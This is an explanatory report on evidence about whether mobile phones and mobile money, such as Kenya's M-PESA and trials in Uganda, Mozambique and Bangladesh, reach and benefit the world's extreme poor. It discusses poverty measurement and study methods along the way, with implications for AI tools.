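# Evidence on whether digital technologies reach and help the poorest, and what it implies for AI

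## Who the poorest are and how a technology's effect on them is measured

Over the past twenty years, mobile phones, digital payments and phone-based advice have spread through most low- and middle-income countries, and artificial intelligence (AI) tools are now spreading too. Economists, doctors and education researchers have tried to find out whether this helps the poorest people. For example, a phone company might open a payment service in a district where most families farm less than a hectare. The question is whether, five years later, the poorest families there eat better or recover faster from a failed harvest than they would have without it.

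A technology can spread quickly to poorer countries without reaching their poorest people. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), steam engines took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20, while middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. But many people in middle-income countries are not poor, and a national count of users does not separate them from those who are. To judge whether a technology reaches and helps the poorest, one has to know who they are, what they have available, and what would have happened without the technology.

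### Who lives in extreme poverty

Since June 2025, the World Bank has counted people as extremely poor if they live on less than $3.00 a day at 2021 purchasing-power prices, meaning less than the local sum that buys what $3.00 bought in the United States in 2021. The World Bank (2026) estimates that 824 million people, or 10.1% of humanity, were below this line in 2024, and projects a slight fall to 9.8% in 2026. The Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) puts the 2026 total at 811 million people and describes the rate as unchanged since 2019. The Bank bases these totals on household surveys, and on projections where surveys are old, so it revises them. Between March and September 2026 it cut its estimate by 22.5 million people, mainly because a new survey lowered the figure for South Asia.

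The average person in this group lives on about $1.95 a day, against a world average of $22, according to the World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world*. That person would need to consume over 50% more to reach the $3.00 poverty line. A technology that raised their consumption by a fifth would be a remarkable success, but it would not change the poverty count. Income, food, health and learning are therefore better outcomes to study than the number of people who cross the line.

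Extreme poverty is now mostly African and mostly rural. In 2023, seven in ten of the extreme poor lived in Sub-Saharan Africa and nearly three-quarters lived in rural areas, according to the World Bank's *How has the profile of extreme poverty changed over the last decade?*. Rural Sub-Saharan Africa had a tenth of the world's population but 53% of its extreme poor. Those shares imply that roughly half of rural people in the region are extremely poor. A service that covered the whole African countryside would therefore reach large numbers of the poorest without targeting them, while a service confined to cities would miss most of them. The World Bank projects that by 2030, 87% of the extreme poor will live in Sub-Saharan Africa, in places affected by fragility and conflict, or in both. Fragility matters for technologies that run through welfare payments, schools and clinics, because these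 services depend on a functioning state.

Children under 15 made up 46% of the extreme poor in 2023. Few children that young open a mobile money account (mobile money is a service that stores and sends money by phone, with shopkeeper agents who exchange it for cash), and fewer still run a business. Most of a technology's benefits therefore have to reach them through a parent, a school or a clinic.

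Poverty data are weak evidence about differences between the sexes. The World Bank puts 11.4% of women and 10.9% of men in extreme poverty, but most countries measure a whole household's consumption and divide it among the members, a method that makes the two rates nearly equal. A wife who gets less than an equal share in a household just above the poverty line is therefore not counted as poor.

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) instead measures poverty by adding up what a household lacks in health, schooling and living conditions. Having no electricity counts as a deprivation, as does having no household member who has completed six years of school. UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2026) reports that 1.2 billion people across 108 countries live in acute poverty, more than eight in ten of them in rural areas. These need not be the same people as those living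 on less than $3.00 a day. A direct record of a household's electricity and schooling is arguably more useful than an estimate of its spending for judging whether it could use a digital service.

### Phones, electricity and reading

Figures on access usually describe whole countries, not the poor within them. The World Bank's World Development Report, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives the following contrasts between country groups.

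| | Low-income countries | High-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who own a mobile phone, 2024 | 63% | 95% |
| People who use the internet, 2024 | about 25% | 93% |
| People with electricity, 2023 | under 50% | nearly all |
| Price of a typical smartphone, as a share of monthly income | about 60% | about 4% |

The extreme poor almost certainly fall below the averages in the first column. Low-income countries have 9% of the world's people and 44% of its extreme poor, so about half of their residents are extremely poor. On average, 63% of adults in these countries own a phone. The World Bank reports that adults in the poorest 40% of households are 8 percentage points less likely to own one than wealthier adults. If the same gap separated the poor half of a low-income country from the other half, about 59% of poor adults there would own a phone. If 80% of the better-off half owned one,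 only 46% of the poor half would. These rough estimates suggest that between two-fifths and a little over half of extremely poor adults in these countries have no phone of their own.

Some people who don't own a phone can still use one, because families share. A woman who borrows her husband's phone can take a call about her child's vaccination, but she can hardly keep private savings on it. Women are 9 percentage points less likely than men to own a phone, and across low- and middle-income countries they are 13% less likely to own a smartphone and 12% less likely to use mobile internet. Income matters more than sex, especially for smartphones, according to the World Bank's *The Global Findex 2025* (2025), which draws on a worldwide survey of how adults handle money.

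Phones need charging, and 666 million people had no electricity in 2023. *Access to Electricity* (Fujs and Kashiwase, 2026) shows that rural Sub-Saharan Africa lags furthest behind. A smartphone that runs a chatbot needs charging more often than a basic phone, which can go for days on one charge. This adds a running cost to a device that already costs more than half a month's income.

Many of the people whom a basic phone could reach cannot read a text message, so the World Bank recommends that AI advice also go out by voice call. The World Bank's AI report estimates that more than 89% of ten-year-olds in Sub-Saharan Africa could not read and understand a simple text as of 2022. The evidence for adults is less direct. The World Bank's *Education and urbanization alone may not end global extreme poverty*, which draws on surveys from 154 economies, finds that extreme poverty is increasingly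 concentrated among people without formal education.

Even people who have the device may not use the service. The World Bank (2025) found that of the 1.3 billion adults without a financial account, nearly 900 million had a phone, including 530 million who had a smartphone.

### How researchers isolate an effect

People who take up a technology tend to be richer and better schooled than people who do not, so comparing users with non-users mostly measures those existing differences. A randomized trial avoids this because a lottery decides who gets the offer. Suppose 1,000 farmers who win the lottery earn an average of $540 a season, and 1,000 who lose earn $500. Because only chance separated the two groups, the technology's effect is about $40 a season.

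This method can understate the benefit of advice when neighbours share it. If the farmers who lost the lottery pick up enough advice from the winners to earn $520, the measured effect shrinks to $20, even though the advice has helped more farmers. Researchers often address this by drawing lots among whole villages or schools rather than individuals.

Many technologies spread before researchers can assign them at random, so quasi-experimental studies rely on uneven rollout or other chance differences in who gets them. Suppose incomes rise from $400 to $460 in districts where mobile money agents arrived early and from $380 to $420 in districts where they arrived late. The early districts gained $60 and the late ones $40, so the estimated effect is $20. This estimate is right only if both sets of districts would have gained the same amount without the agents. If the company sent agents first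 to places where trade was already picking up, the estimate would wrongly include growth that began before they arrived. An advantage of quasi-experimental studies is that they can follow a whole country for a decade, which few trials can afford to do.

Most trials report an intention-to-treat effect, the average effect on everyone who received the offer, whether or not they used it. If a quarter of the 1,000 farmers offered an advice line use it, and each user gains $160, the intention-to-treat effect is $40. Dividing the $40 by the share who used the line gives the $160 gain per user, provided that the offer did nothing for the farmers who ignored it. Both numbers are correct, but if a ministry pays to offer the line to everyone, the average gain is $40 per farmer, so it helps to check whether a headline figure is the gain per user or per farmer offered the line.

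Studies usually report effects on learning in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread, which allows comparison between different tests. On a test with an SD of 10 points, a programme that adds 2 points has an effect of 0.2 SD, enough to move the middle pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. On a test where scores spread twice as widely, the same 2 points are only 0.1 SD. A modest gain in learning can therefore look large in a trial where pupils have similar scores.

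Health studies often use odds ratios, which are the odds of an outcome in one group divided by the odds in another. A ratio of 1 means no difference. If 50% of mothers who receive phone messages attend a clinic and 40% of other mothers do, the odds are 1.0 and 0.67, and the odds ratio is 1.5. Attendance is a quarter higher among the mothers who receive messages, but the ratio is easily misread as an increase of half.

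A trial that finds a gain of $40, with a margin of error of $50 either way, is too small to show whether the technology helped. The margin of error for the poorest fifth of its participants is more than twice as wide, because that sample is one-fifth the size. So when researchers report "no significant difference" between poor and better-off participants, they have often learned very little about whether a difference exists.

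### From reach to welfare

A technology improves someone's life at the end of a chain. It has to get to the person at all, which is reach. The person then has to keep using it for long enough to matter, which is sustained use. The use has to change what the person does: plant on a different date, say, or take a feverish child to the clinic sooner. And the change has to pay off in food, income, health or learning. A simple formula ties these together:

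average gain in the target group = reach × sustained use × effect per user

The last term, the effect per user, depends on how many users change their behaviour and how much they gain from it. In a hypothetical advice service for 1,000 extremely poor farming households, half of those that keep using it change how they farm and earn 40% more as a result, so the average effect per user is 20%, which is very large. But only 400 of the 1,000 households have the right kind of phone, a signal and a language the service supports, and only 100 of those still use it after a year. Reach is therefore 0.4, sustained use is 0.25, and the average gain across all 1,000 households is 0.4 × 0.25 × 20%, or 2%. For someone living on $1.95 a day, that is about 4 cents a day.

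A less impressive service that adds only 3% to a user's income, but reaches 90% of households and keeps 90% of them, produces an average gain of 2.4%, slightly more than the impressive one. Because the terms multiply, a low value for any one of them limits the average gain. A better algorithm mainly increases the effect per user, so it does nothing for the 600 households outside the network.

The formula is a way to organise the factors and should not be relied on too heavily. Its terms are not independent, since people who stay with a service are often the ones it suits, and doubling reach may bring in people who gain less. It also leaves out effects on non-users. For example, a grandmother without a phone may eat better because her son in the city can now send money to a neighbour who has one. The formula works best for front-end tools, which citizens use directly. With a back-end tool,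 such as a forecast that a relief agency uses to decide where to send food, the household needs no device, and reach depends on the agency.

### How benefits miss the poorest

A technology may help poor people less than it could for several reasons, which call for different remedies. The most obvious is exclusion, where the technology doesn't reach people because they lack a phone, a document, a network, literacy or a supported language. Exclusion lowers reach, which an ordinary survey of who owns and uses what will show.

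Unequal returns, where poor people use a technology but gain less than better-off users or even lose, are harder to detect. For example, two farmers might receive the same correct advice to buy improved seed. One has two hectares and cash on hand, and earns $100 more. The other has half a hectare, must borrow for the seed, and earns $10 more. The average gain is $55, and only a study that splits its results by wealth will show that the poorer farmer gained much less.

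Equal percentage gains can hide unequal gains in money. A service that added 5% to everybody's consumption would give about 10 cents a day to a person on $1.95 and $1.10 to a person on the world average of $22. The World Bank makes this point about growth in general. Even if the extreme poor had kept pace with the world average in percentage terms since 1990, the gap in dollars would have widened. They fell behind in percentage terms too, and the gap grew from about $11 a day to $20. Whether a technology "benefits the poor equally" therefore depends on whether gains are measured in percentages or in money, and it is not always clear which a study uses.

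Elite capture occurs when officials, intermediaries or local notables take benefits meant for others. For example, a village head might put his cousins on the list for a cash grant, or a shopkeeper who pays out digital transfers might keep a cut. Some of this appears as leakage, the share of a public benefit that leaves the treasury but doesn't reach the intended recipient. If the government sends $100 and the household receives $88, leakage is 12%. Cheaper handsets will not reduce elite capture. Stricter identity checks may, but they can also exclude eligible people, such as a widow whose fingerprints are too worn to scan. Both outcomes save money, so total savings don't show how much came from reducing capture and how much from excluding eligible people.

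### Why trial samples are often not the poorest

Many trials recruit people through something the poorest lack. Trials of text messages need phone numbers, trials of classroom software need pupils who are in school, and trials of business advice need people who already run a business. These requirements are reasonable, but in low-income countries a phone requirement alone excludes 37% of adults and a larger share of the poor. Researchers also need partner organisations and safe roads, so they tend to avoid the conflict zones where many of the extreme poor live. Follow-up surveys then lose people who move or change their number.

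Such a trial measures sustained use multiplied by effect per user, among people the technology had already reached. If researchers had tested the imaginary advice service on only the 400 reachable households, they would have found an intention-to-treat effect of 5%. That figure would be accurate for those 400, but the gain across all 1,000 households is still 2%, so a government that planned on 5% would get less than half the gain it expected.

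A full survey of household consumption is long and expensive, so many researchers running trials instead rank participants by an index of possessions, such as a metal roof, a bicycle or a few goats, and call the bottom fifth poor. This measures poverty only relative to the other participants. The bottom fifth of a group of smartphone owners in Nairobi may live comfortably above $3.00 a day, in which case a finding that they gained as much as everyone else would not be evidence about extreme poverty.

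## M-PESA in Kenya

M-PESA is a mobile money service that the Kenyan phone company Safaricom launched in March 2007 (*pesa* is Swahili for money). Within four years, about 70% of Kenyan adults had an account. The best-known evidence on its effects on the poor comes from two studies by the economists William Jack and Tavneet Suri, which are quasi-experimental because access to the service was not randomized. The second study is the source of the often-repeated claim that mobile money lifted 194,000 Kenyan households out of extreme poverty.

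### How mobile money works

Kenyans sent money by phone before M-PESA existed. *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money* (Suri and Jack, 2016) explains that a worker in the city would buy prepaid airtime and transfer it to a relative, who sold it to someone nearby for cash, sometimes at a discount. Safaricom turned this practice into a service, M-PESA, in which shopkeepers replaced the airtime buyer as the source of cash.

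Suppose a mason in Nairobi wants to send 1,000 shillings (about $13 at the time) to his mother 200 km away. He registers with his identity card and hands the cash to an agent, usually a shopkeeper who also sells airtime or groceries. The agent sends 1,000 shillings of electronic money from her M-PESA account to his, and he forwards it to his mother by text message. His mother walks to an agent in her village, sends the agent there the electronic money and receives cash. Safaricom uses ordinary bank accounts to hold the cash that backs all these balances, and it pays customers no interest.

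*Risk Sharing and Transactions Costs* (Jack and Suri, 2014) reports that deposits were free, each transfer cost a flat 30 shillings, and withdrawals cost 1–2%. The mason and his mother would therefore pay 40 to 50 shillings between them on a transfer of 1,000. A bus courier charged about 145 shillings on average and the postal bank 184, while taking the money home in person cost at least 400 shillings each way in bus fare. The flat fee was a larger share of small transfers, at 15% of 200 shillings compared with 3% of 1,000.

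The agents matter as much as the software. By April 2011 there were about 28,000 agents, in a country with roughly 1,000 bank branches. An agent can pay out only the cash in her drawer and accept deposits only up to the electronic money in her account. In Jack and Suri's survey, 31% of agents ran out of electronic money at least once a fortnight, and 16% ran out of cash that often. A customer with several agents nearby can try another one, which is why both studies count the agents around each household.

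### Help after a bad season

Poor families often rely on relatives when a crop fails or someone falls ill, but relatives who live nearby tend to suffer the same misfortunes. Suri told MIT News that two neighbouring villages in the same drought cannot help each other. Help has to come from people further away, and M-PESA made it much cheaper for them to send money.

To find out whether this made a difference, Jack and Suri surveyed 3,000 households in September 2008 and went back in late 2009 and mid-2010, reinterviewing 2,282 of them. Over that period, the share of households with an M-PESA user rose from 43% to 70%. In each round, at least half of the households reported an unexpected bad event in the previous six months. Jack and Suri compared how consumption then changed in households with and without a user.

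Non-users' consumption fell by about 7% after a bad event, while users' consumption did not measurably fall. The 7% estimate is imprecise, but the difference between the two groups is clearer. When someone fell ill, non-users cut their non-medical spending by 8 to 10% and were less likely to spend on education. Users paid the medical bills without cutting back elsewhere.

Most of the difference seems to come from remittances, money sent by relatives and friends. After a bad event, users received about 1,000 extra shillings over six months, or about 4% of a year's consumption. Outside Nairobi, the gap between users' and non-users' losses was about 6%, so remittances could account for two-thirds of it. Users also received money from more people.

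Three checks make the finding fairly strong. M-PESA users were richer and better schooled than non-users, but the result held when Jack and Suri allowed for differences in schooling, occupation, bank accounts and phone ownership. They also compared households by how many agents were nearby, regardless of whether the households used the service. Those with more agents within one or two kilometres had smaller losses after bad events, while the number of agents within 20 kilometres made no difference. In survey data from 1997 to 2007, before M-PESA could have had any effect, households in areas that later got many agents coped with poor rains no better than others.

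The protection was concentrated in the bottom three-fifths of the sample by wealth. Jack and Suri found no significant effect in the top two-fifths, probably because richer families could already cope. In the full sample, food consumption held up for both users and non-users. Among rural and farming households, excluding the richest fifth, living near agents protected food consumption as well.

### Consumption and poverty by 2014

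To study whether M-PESA reduced poverty, and not only whether it helped households avoid losses in bad years, Suri and Jack surveyed the same households again in 2011 and 2014, for five rounds in all. They dropped Nairobi after 2011 because so many families there had moved away. Elsewhere they lost 35% of households over the six years, and the main results are based on 1,593 households. The effects on poverty were at least as large in villages where they lost fewer households.

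Suri and Jack compared households by how much the number of agents within 1 km of their homes grew between 2008 and 2010. The average household gained 4.7 agents, but 55% gained none. They ignored agents who arrived after 2010, because by then companies may have been placing them where demand was rising. They also compared households only within the same "location", an administrative unit of about 3,000 households, to avoid comparing a port city with a remote farming district.

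| Effect of each extra agent within 1 km | All households | Female-headed households |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption per person in 2014 | +1.2% | +3.1% |
| Growth in consumption per person, 2008–2014 | −0.3% (not significant) | +1.4% |
| Share living on under $1.25 a day in 2014 | −0.7 percentage points | −1.5 percentage points |

The effects are large for female-headed households. Those that gained six agents consumed 18.5% more per person in 2014 than those that gained none, and their extreme poverty rate was 9.2 percentage points lower. The rate across the whole sample was 43.3%.

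The middle row of the table shows that, on average, consumption did not grow faster where more agents arrived, as it should have if new agents raised everyone's consumption. The first two rows cover the same households with the same controls, so subtracting one from the other gives the gap that already existed in 2008. Households were then already consuming about 1.5% more for each agent they would later gain. For female-headed households, more than half of the 18.5% gap already existed in 2008.

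Some of the gap may be an early benefit of M-PESA, which was already 18 months old at the first survey. Suri and Jack left 2008 consumption out of their checks on agent placement for this reason. Alternatively, the number of agents may have grown more around families who were already better off. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right, but the growth figures avoid bias from lasting differences between households, and they show a gain only for female-headed households.

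Consumption growth in male-headed households was, if anything, slightly negative where agents arrived. Paul Gubbins suggests in *A close look at the long-term impacts of mobile money study* (2017) that this may be because male-headed households sent money to female-headed ones. About 78% of Kenya's female-headed households have a single parent, which makes them likely recipients. Suri and Jack partly rely on another explanation, that women saved more and moved from farming into trade. They found no significant rise in migration and acknowledge that they lack definitive evidence on the mechanism.

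### From 1,593 households to 194,000

Suri and Jack calculate the national figure in the paper's supplement. Each new agent lowered extreme poverty by 0.7 percentage points, and the average household gained 4.7 agents, so mobile money lowered extreme poverty by about 3.3 points. They multiplied this by the number of Kenyan households, leaving out Nairobi, the north, and 17% of the rest to allow for families they had lost track of. The result, 194,000 households, implies a base of roughly 6 million.

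Suri and Jack call this a lower bound because they assumed no benefit for the households they left out. The calculation is cautious only in that respect. It also assumes that the average household in the rest of Kenya gained as many agents as the average household in the sample. The original survey skipped areas that had no agent in 2008 and deliberately oversampled areas with many, and Gubbins notes that 64.5% of its households were urban, more than double the national share. A typical rural family probably gained fewer than 4.7 agents. By itself, the margin of error on the 0.7-point estimate gives a range of about 85,000 to 300,000 households. The calculation also uses poverty levels in 2014 rather than changes since 2008, so it includes any part of the gap that M-PESA did not cause.

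The evidence that 185,000 women took up business or retail as their main occupation is weaker in the main sample. Suri and Jack report a p-value of 0.15 after adjusting for the number of outcomes they tested, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The evidence that women left farming is much stronger, and the move into business is clearer in the villages where fewer families dropped out of the survey.

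### Objections from Bateman, Duvendack and Loubere

The best-known criticism of the 2016 paper is Bateman, Duvendack and Loubere's 2019 paper, *Is fin-tech the new panacea for poverty alleviation and local development?* They argue that the 2016 study has no control group, that the effects it attributes to agents are due to wealth, and that it leaves out failed businesses, debt and the profits that go to Safaricom's shareholders.

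Suri and Jack compared households that gained more agents with households that gained few or none. A national boom or slump would have affected both groups, so the complaint about the control group is mistaken. Almost nobody in the study lacked access altogether, however, so Suri and Jack measured the effect of a denser agent network rather than of mobile money itself.

Bateman and colleagues make a stronger objection when they say that agents seek out richer customers. Suri and Jack had already answered that Safaricom was overwhelmed with applications and did not know where most applicants' shops were. This addresses how Safaricom approved agents, but not where applicants chose to open, and each needed a bank account and about $1,200 to start. However, comparing households within one location removes most of the contrast between rich cities and poor countryside, and household wealth in 2008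 did not predict agent growth. Having a bank account did, but the difference was only 0.4 of an agent. Given this evidence and the consumption gap in 2008, the objection partly holds. It weakens the claim that the average household gained, but affects the growth result for female-headed households less.

Bateman and colleagues point out that many small businesses fail, citing a Kenyan government survey in which almost 46% of small firms closed within a year. But Suri and Jack measured consumption across all the households near agents, including any whose business had already failed, so the average already accounts for failures by 2014. The objection does apply to the finding that 185,000 women changed occupation, because that finding doesn't show whether their new work paid or lasted.

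New traders may also take customers from existing ones. If both live near the same agents, the estimated average effect already includes the existing trader's loss. But if the existing trader lives farther away, among the comparison households, her loss makes the benefit look larger than it is. Suri and Jack did not test for this, so the objection remains open. It matters most for a national total meant to count net gains.

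The supplement has some evidence on debt that Bateman and colleagues do not discuss. Households that gained more agents were no more likely to have taken a loan, and female-headed ones were slightly less likely. However, the data show only whether a household had borrowed, not how much or whether it could repay. They also stop in 2014, and lending by phone grew a great deal afterwards. The study therefore provides no evidence of over-indebtedness during its own period, but it cannot rule it out for later years.

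Safaricom made a profit of about $620 million in the year to March 2019, and M-PESA brought in just over 31% of its revenue. The British company Vodafone owned 40% of the shares and the Kenyan government 35%. These profits don't reduce the measured gain, because the surveys counted what households bought after paying their fees. But fees could have been lower and the gain larger, which is an argument about ownership and pricing.

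Perhaps the most useful objection is that M-PESA moves money between relatives, so a family whose relatives are all destitute has nobody to ask. The 2014 study supports this, since it found that remittances were the main way M-PESA helped households. Neither study splits its results by how well off a household's relatives were, so the results don't show how much families with the poorest relatives gained.

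### How poor the gainers were

Of the people in the 2014 survey, 43.3% lived on less than $1.25 a day and 66% on less than $2. These shares can't be compared with poverty rates at the current $3.00 line, because Gubbins converts $1.25 to about 115 shillings, which is roughly the market exchange rate, not a purchasing-power rate.

For a household near that line, Gubbins calculates that a typical increase in agents meant about 6 shillings (7 US cents) more per person per day. For a female-headed household, the increase was 18 shillings using the 2014 levels, but only 7 using growth since 2008. In a 2016 survey he cites, female-headed households were only slightly more likely than male-headed ones to be among the poorest two-fifths of Kenyans (44% against 39%).

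Suri and Jack found no clear difference in gains between the poorer half of households and the rest. Households without a bank account may have gained more, though Suri and Jack warn that this result is less robust. The survey excluded the sparsely populated north, home to 8% of the population, because it had few phone masts and agents. Gubbins counts the excluded areas there among the country's poorest. The studies therefore show benefits for many poor Kenyans whom the network had reached, but provide no evidence about those it had not.

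No re-analysis of the Kenyan data seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, and recent work has looked at other countries. *Long-term impacts of mobile money on expenditure, poverty, and inequality in Tanzania* (Abiona, Nnaji and colleagues, 2026) uses household surveys from 2010 to 2020 to study how mobile money relates to spending and poverty after heatwaves. Researchers have run randomized trials of mobile money elsewhere.

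## Mobile money trials in Uganda, Mozambique and Bangladesh

The Kenyan studies of M-PESA could not rule out that more agents had opened near families who were already doing better, and their surveys left out the most remote parts of the country. In three later trials with poor rural families, researchers randomly chose who got mobile money or help using it, which removes the doubt about agents' locations. Mobile money helped in Mozambique and Bangladesh but changed very little in northern Uganda.

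### The three lotteries

Northern Uganda was the most isolated setting. *The Impact of Mobile Money on Poor Rural Households* (Wieser, Bruhn and colleagues, 2019, revised 2022) reports that only 28% of households there owned a phone, compared with 69% in Jack and Suri's Kenyan sample. The typical household spent about 33,000 shillings per person a month, or roughly $9 at the market exchange rate. The researchers grouped small census areas into 658 clusters and randomly selected 329. In the first half of 2017, a contractor for the phone company Airtel looked for shopkeepers in the selected clusters who could become agents, then trained and equipped them, but did not help residents register. The researchers excluded areas without an Airtel signal and areas where they found no business that could act as an agent, so even this sample omits the most isolated places.

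Batista and Vicente, in *Is Mobile Money Changing Rural Africa?* (2021), describe a trial in 102 villages in southern Mozambique where nobody had offered mobile money before. In 2012, a local shopkeeper in each of half the villages became an agent for a service called mKesh. Villagers could learn how it worked at a play and a public meeting. Campaigners then helped about 16 people in each of these villages to register and gave each person 76 meticais (about $3) to practise with. All 102 villages had a phone signal and a bank branch in their district where agents could get cash.

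The mobile money service bKash was already available in Bangladesh, so Lee, Morduch and colleagues (2021), in *Poverty and Migration in the Digital Age*, randomly assigned training in how to use it rather than access to it. They recruited 815 pairs, each made up of a family in Gaibandha, one of the country's poorest districts, and a relative working in the capital, Dhaka. The bKash menus were in English, which few of the villagers could read. The training took 30 to 45 minutes and included a translation of the menus, at least five practice transfers and help with the forms. It cost $11.36 per pair, nearly half of it in payments for attending.

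The Bangladeshi families were very poor. Many came from a charity's list of "ultrapoor" households, which owned no farmland and skipped meals in the lean season, and those families referred similar households. About half of the sample lived below the World Bank's poverty line at the time, $1.90 a day at 2011 prices.

### Who used the service

| | Northern Uganda | Southern Mozambique | Gaibandha, Bangladesh |
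|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | 28% of households owned one | 97% of households approached had a number | 99% of families had access to one |
| Relatives elsewhere | 15% of households had received money from outside in six months | About a third of households had a migrant | Every family had a migrant in Dhaka |
| What the lottery assigned | Agents | Agents, village meetings, help with registering | Training, help with registering |
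| Use in the group offered it | 18% in three months | 76% in the first year | 70% in 13 months |
| Use in the comparison group | 18% | About 1% | 22% |

The estimated increase in use in Uganda is 0.2 percentage points, give or take about 2.5. One reason the estimate is so small is that only 35% of the clusters on the contractor's list got an agent, though many other agents opened within a kilometre of a listed cluster. If the whole effect came from the clusters with an agent, use there could have risen by up to about 8 points without the trial clearly detecting it. Even an 8-point rise would be far below the increases in the other two countries.

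The researchers asked 3,116 Ugandan households why they had never used mobile money. The most common reason, given by 44%, was that they did not have enough money. Another 27% said they had no transactions to make, and 18% said they had no phone. Only 7% said they knew too little about the service.

A much more favourable account of the Ugandan trial still circulates. Bruhn and Wieser (2019), which has the same title as the 2022 revision, analysed 331 areas and reported that agents had nearly doubled non-farm self-employment in the more remote areas, from 3.4% to 6.4%, and cut the share of households with very low food security from 62.9% to 47.2%. A World Bank blog post took this as strong evidence that mobile money improves lives even in very poor and remote places. The revision covers twice as many areas and finds no robust effect on self-employment and no average effect on food security.

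In Mozambique, many people used mKesh but few used it often. Wieser and colleagues cite 2.5 to 6.5 transactions per person a year, at least half of them airtime purchases. The average household received fewer than one transfer a year, according to VoxDev's *The impact of mobile money on poor rural households* (2023), a summary by the Ugandan trial's researchers. Even a rare transfer can matter if it comes in a bad month.

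### What changed for families in the villages

In Bangladesh, migrants in the training group sent home 12% more money than they otherwise would have. This intention-to-treat effect is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. For migrants who became active users because of the training, the increase was 26%, and their families' daily consumption per person rose by 7.5%. Across all families offered the training, consumption rose by 3.6%. From a starting point of about 62 taka a day, these gains are roughly 6 and 3 US cents, respectively. The consumption estimates are also imprecise, but a broader index that includes meals and calories rose clearly.

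Most of these families were so far below Bangladesh's poverty line that the share in poverty did not change. Lee and colleagues also used a measure that gives extra weight to deep poverty. It squares each poor person's shortfall from the line, so someone 40% below counts as 0.16 and someone 10% below as 0.01. The average fell by about a fifth among the families offered training and by 42% among the active users. Consumption rose most at the bottom of the sample, which is unusual for a technology.

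Active users were also 12 percentage points less likely to need a loan (about 59% of families had been borrowing each year). They ate better in the lean season, and their school-age children studied for an extra 0.6 hours a day. The health of the village families did not change. Lee and colleagues lost track of only 2 of 815 families. However, they had not published an analysis plan beforehand, and the rise in remittances was clear only among the families from the charity's list.

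The evidence of benefits in Mozambique is strongest for periods after floods and other shocks. In January 2013, about six months after the campaign, a major flood hit 69% of the villages, and those with mKesh were hit as often as those without. Households in the mKesh villages received more money after such events and went hungry less often. Nova SBE, the economists' own university, reports that vulnerability to hunger fell by 8–13% in communities that had suffered floods or other economic shocks. The study's journal version, *Is mobile money changing rural Africa?* (2025), also finds that welfare rose most when a village or household had suffered a shock.

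The results for ordinary spending are harder to trust. J-PAL's *Digital financial services to improve formalized access and inclusion* (2024), a review by a research network that runs randomized trials, reports that households in the Mozambican trial spent 35.2% more in the first year and 24.3% more in the second. But in 2021, Batista and Vicente reported no significant effect on the consumption of households that had not suffered a shock. An increase of a third is also hard to explain with fewer than one mobile transfer a year. The finding that households were better protected against hunger is safer, because it appears in both the earlier and the later accounts.

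Even in Uganda, households that already received money from relatives may have spent less on travel to collect it. At the start, they paid an average of 7,400 shillings for transport, more than a fifth of what a typical person spent in a month. Those costs seem to have fallen sharply in the areas where Airtel did the most business and the contractor spent more time. The share of households cutting meals there was 6.8 percentage points lower than the 48.7% in comparison areas. Neither result remains statistically significant once Wieser and colleagues adjust for the number of outcomes they tested, so both are suggestive at most.

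### Migration, farming and the workers in Dhaka

Mobile money also increased migration out of the Mozambican villages, by 14.5 percentage points according to J-PAL. Batista and Vicente attribute this to better insurance. A family takes less of a risk by letting a son move to the city if he can send money within minutes when the harvest fails. Farm work and farm investment in the villages fell over time.

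The households were probably better off, since their hunger fell and their reported well-being improved while they farmed less. A ministry that had backed mobile money to modernise farming would still call this a failure, and a study of mobile money that measured only fertiliser and harvests would have recorded a loss and missed the gains.

In Bangladesh, the extra money came from migrants who were poor themselves. They earned about $100 a month and already sent home nearly a third of it. Across the training group, remittances rose by 316 taka a month, or about $49 a year. The village families' consumption rose by about $40 a year for a household of four. So the training mostly moved money within families, as a cheaper transfer service would, and created little new income in the villages.

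The workers made up for some of this by working more, especially women in garment factories. Among active users, savings rose by 38% and poverty fell by 11%, although the poverty estimate is less certain. But migrants in the training group also reported worse physical and emotional health, which a survey of the villages alone would have missed. Lee and colleagues think that easier transfers put pressure on migrants to work longer hours and send more money.

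### Why a relative in the city matters

Comparing mobile money with the methods it replaced makes the results from the three countries easier to reconcile. Focus groups told Lee and colleagues that getting 4,000 taka (about $48) from Dhaka to the north-west cost 780 taka in fares and lost earnings if taken in person, 200 taka through a bus driver and 79 taka through bKash. In Mozambique, bus drivers typically charged 20% and sometimes failed to deliver the money. Cheaper transfers directly benefit only families that have someone to send them money.

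All the Bangladeshi families had a migrant, as did about a third of the Mozambican households. In northern Uganda, only 15% of households had received any money from outside in the previous six months. If consumption in each of those households had risen by 7.5%, as it did for active users in Bangladesh, the average across the Ugandan sample would have risen by 1.1%. If only those in the 35% of clusters with an agent had benefited, the average would have risen by 0.4%. Household surveys are rarely precise enough to detect gains that small. The Ugandan result is therefore consistent with real benefits for a minority, but it gives little reason to expect a new agent to help the average family.

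Another explanation, from Wieser and colleagues, is that both successful trials included help with registering and practice, while the Ugandan one did not. VoxDev's summary concludes that agents need this kind of additional support. But the Ugandans' own answers point more to lack of money and lack of anyone to transact with, and Wieser and colleagues concede that information and help with registering would probably not have led to widespread use. None of the three trials varied the amount of support separately from the share of families with migrants, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

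Families without a migrant might still gain indirectly if a neighbour who receives money shares it or hires someone. In a quasi-experimental study of droughts and floods in Tanzania, which Lee and colleagues describe, Emma Riley found that households using mobile money kept up their consumption, but found no evidence of benefits for those who did not use it. Other research in Bangladesh found that seasonal migration raised wages in the villages people left, which helps landless labourers, but also raised food prices, which hurts them.

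A family without a migrant can also send one, as many did in Mozambique. A bus fare may be all that stops them. In an earlier experiment near Gaibandha, an offer of $8.50 led 22% of households to send someone to the city for the lean season, and the families of those who went consumed about a third more. Mobile money makes migration more worthwhile, but it doesn't cover the fare, and an elderly couple or a mother alone with infants may have nobody to send.

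### How typical these results are

J-PAL's review covers 28 randomized evaluations of digital finance, and most found some benefit. Households coped better with shocks, people saved more when their mobile accounts were linked to a bank, and women who ran small businesses often earned more. In Kenya, parents who received a mobile-linked savings account along with information about schooling were 6 percentage points more likely to enrol their child in high school than parents who received only the information. J-PAL describes each study's results separately and does not calculate an average effect.

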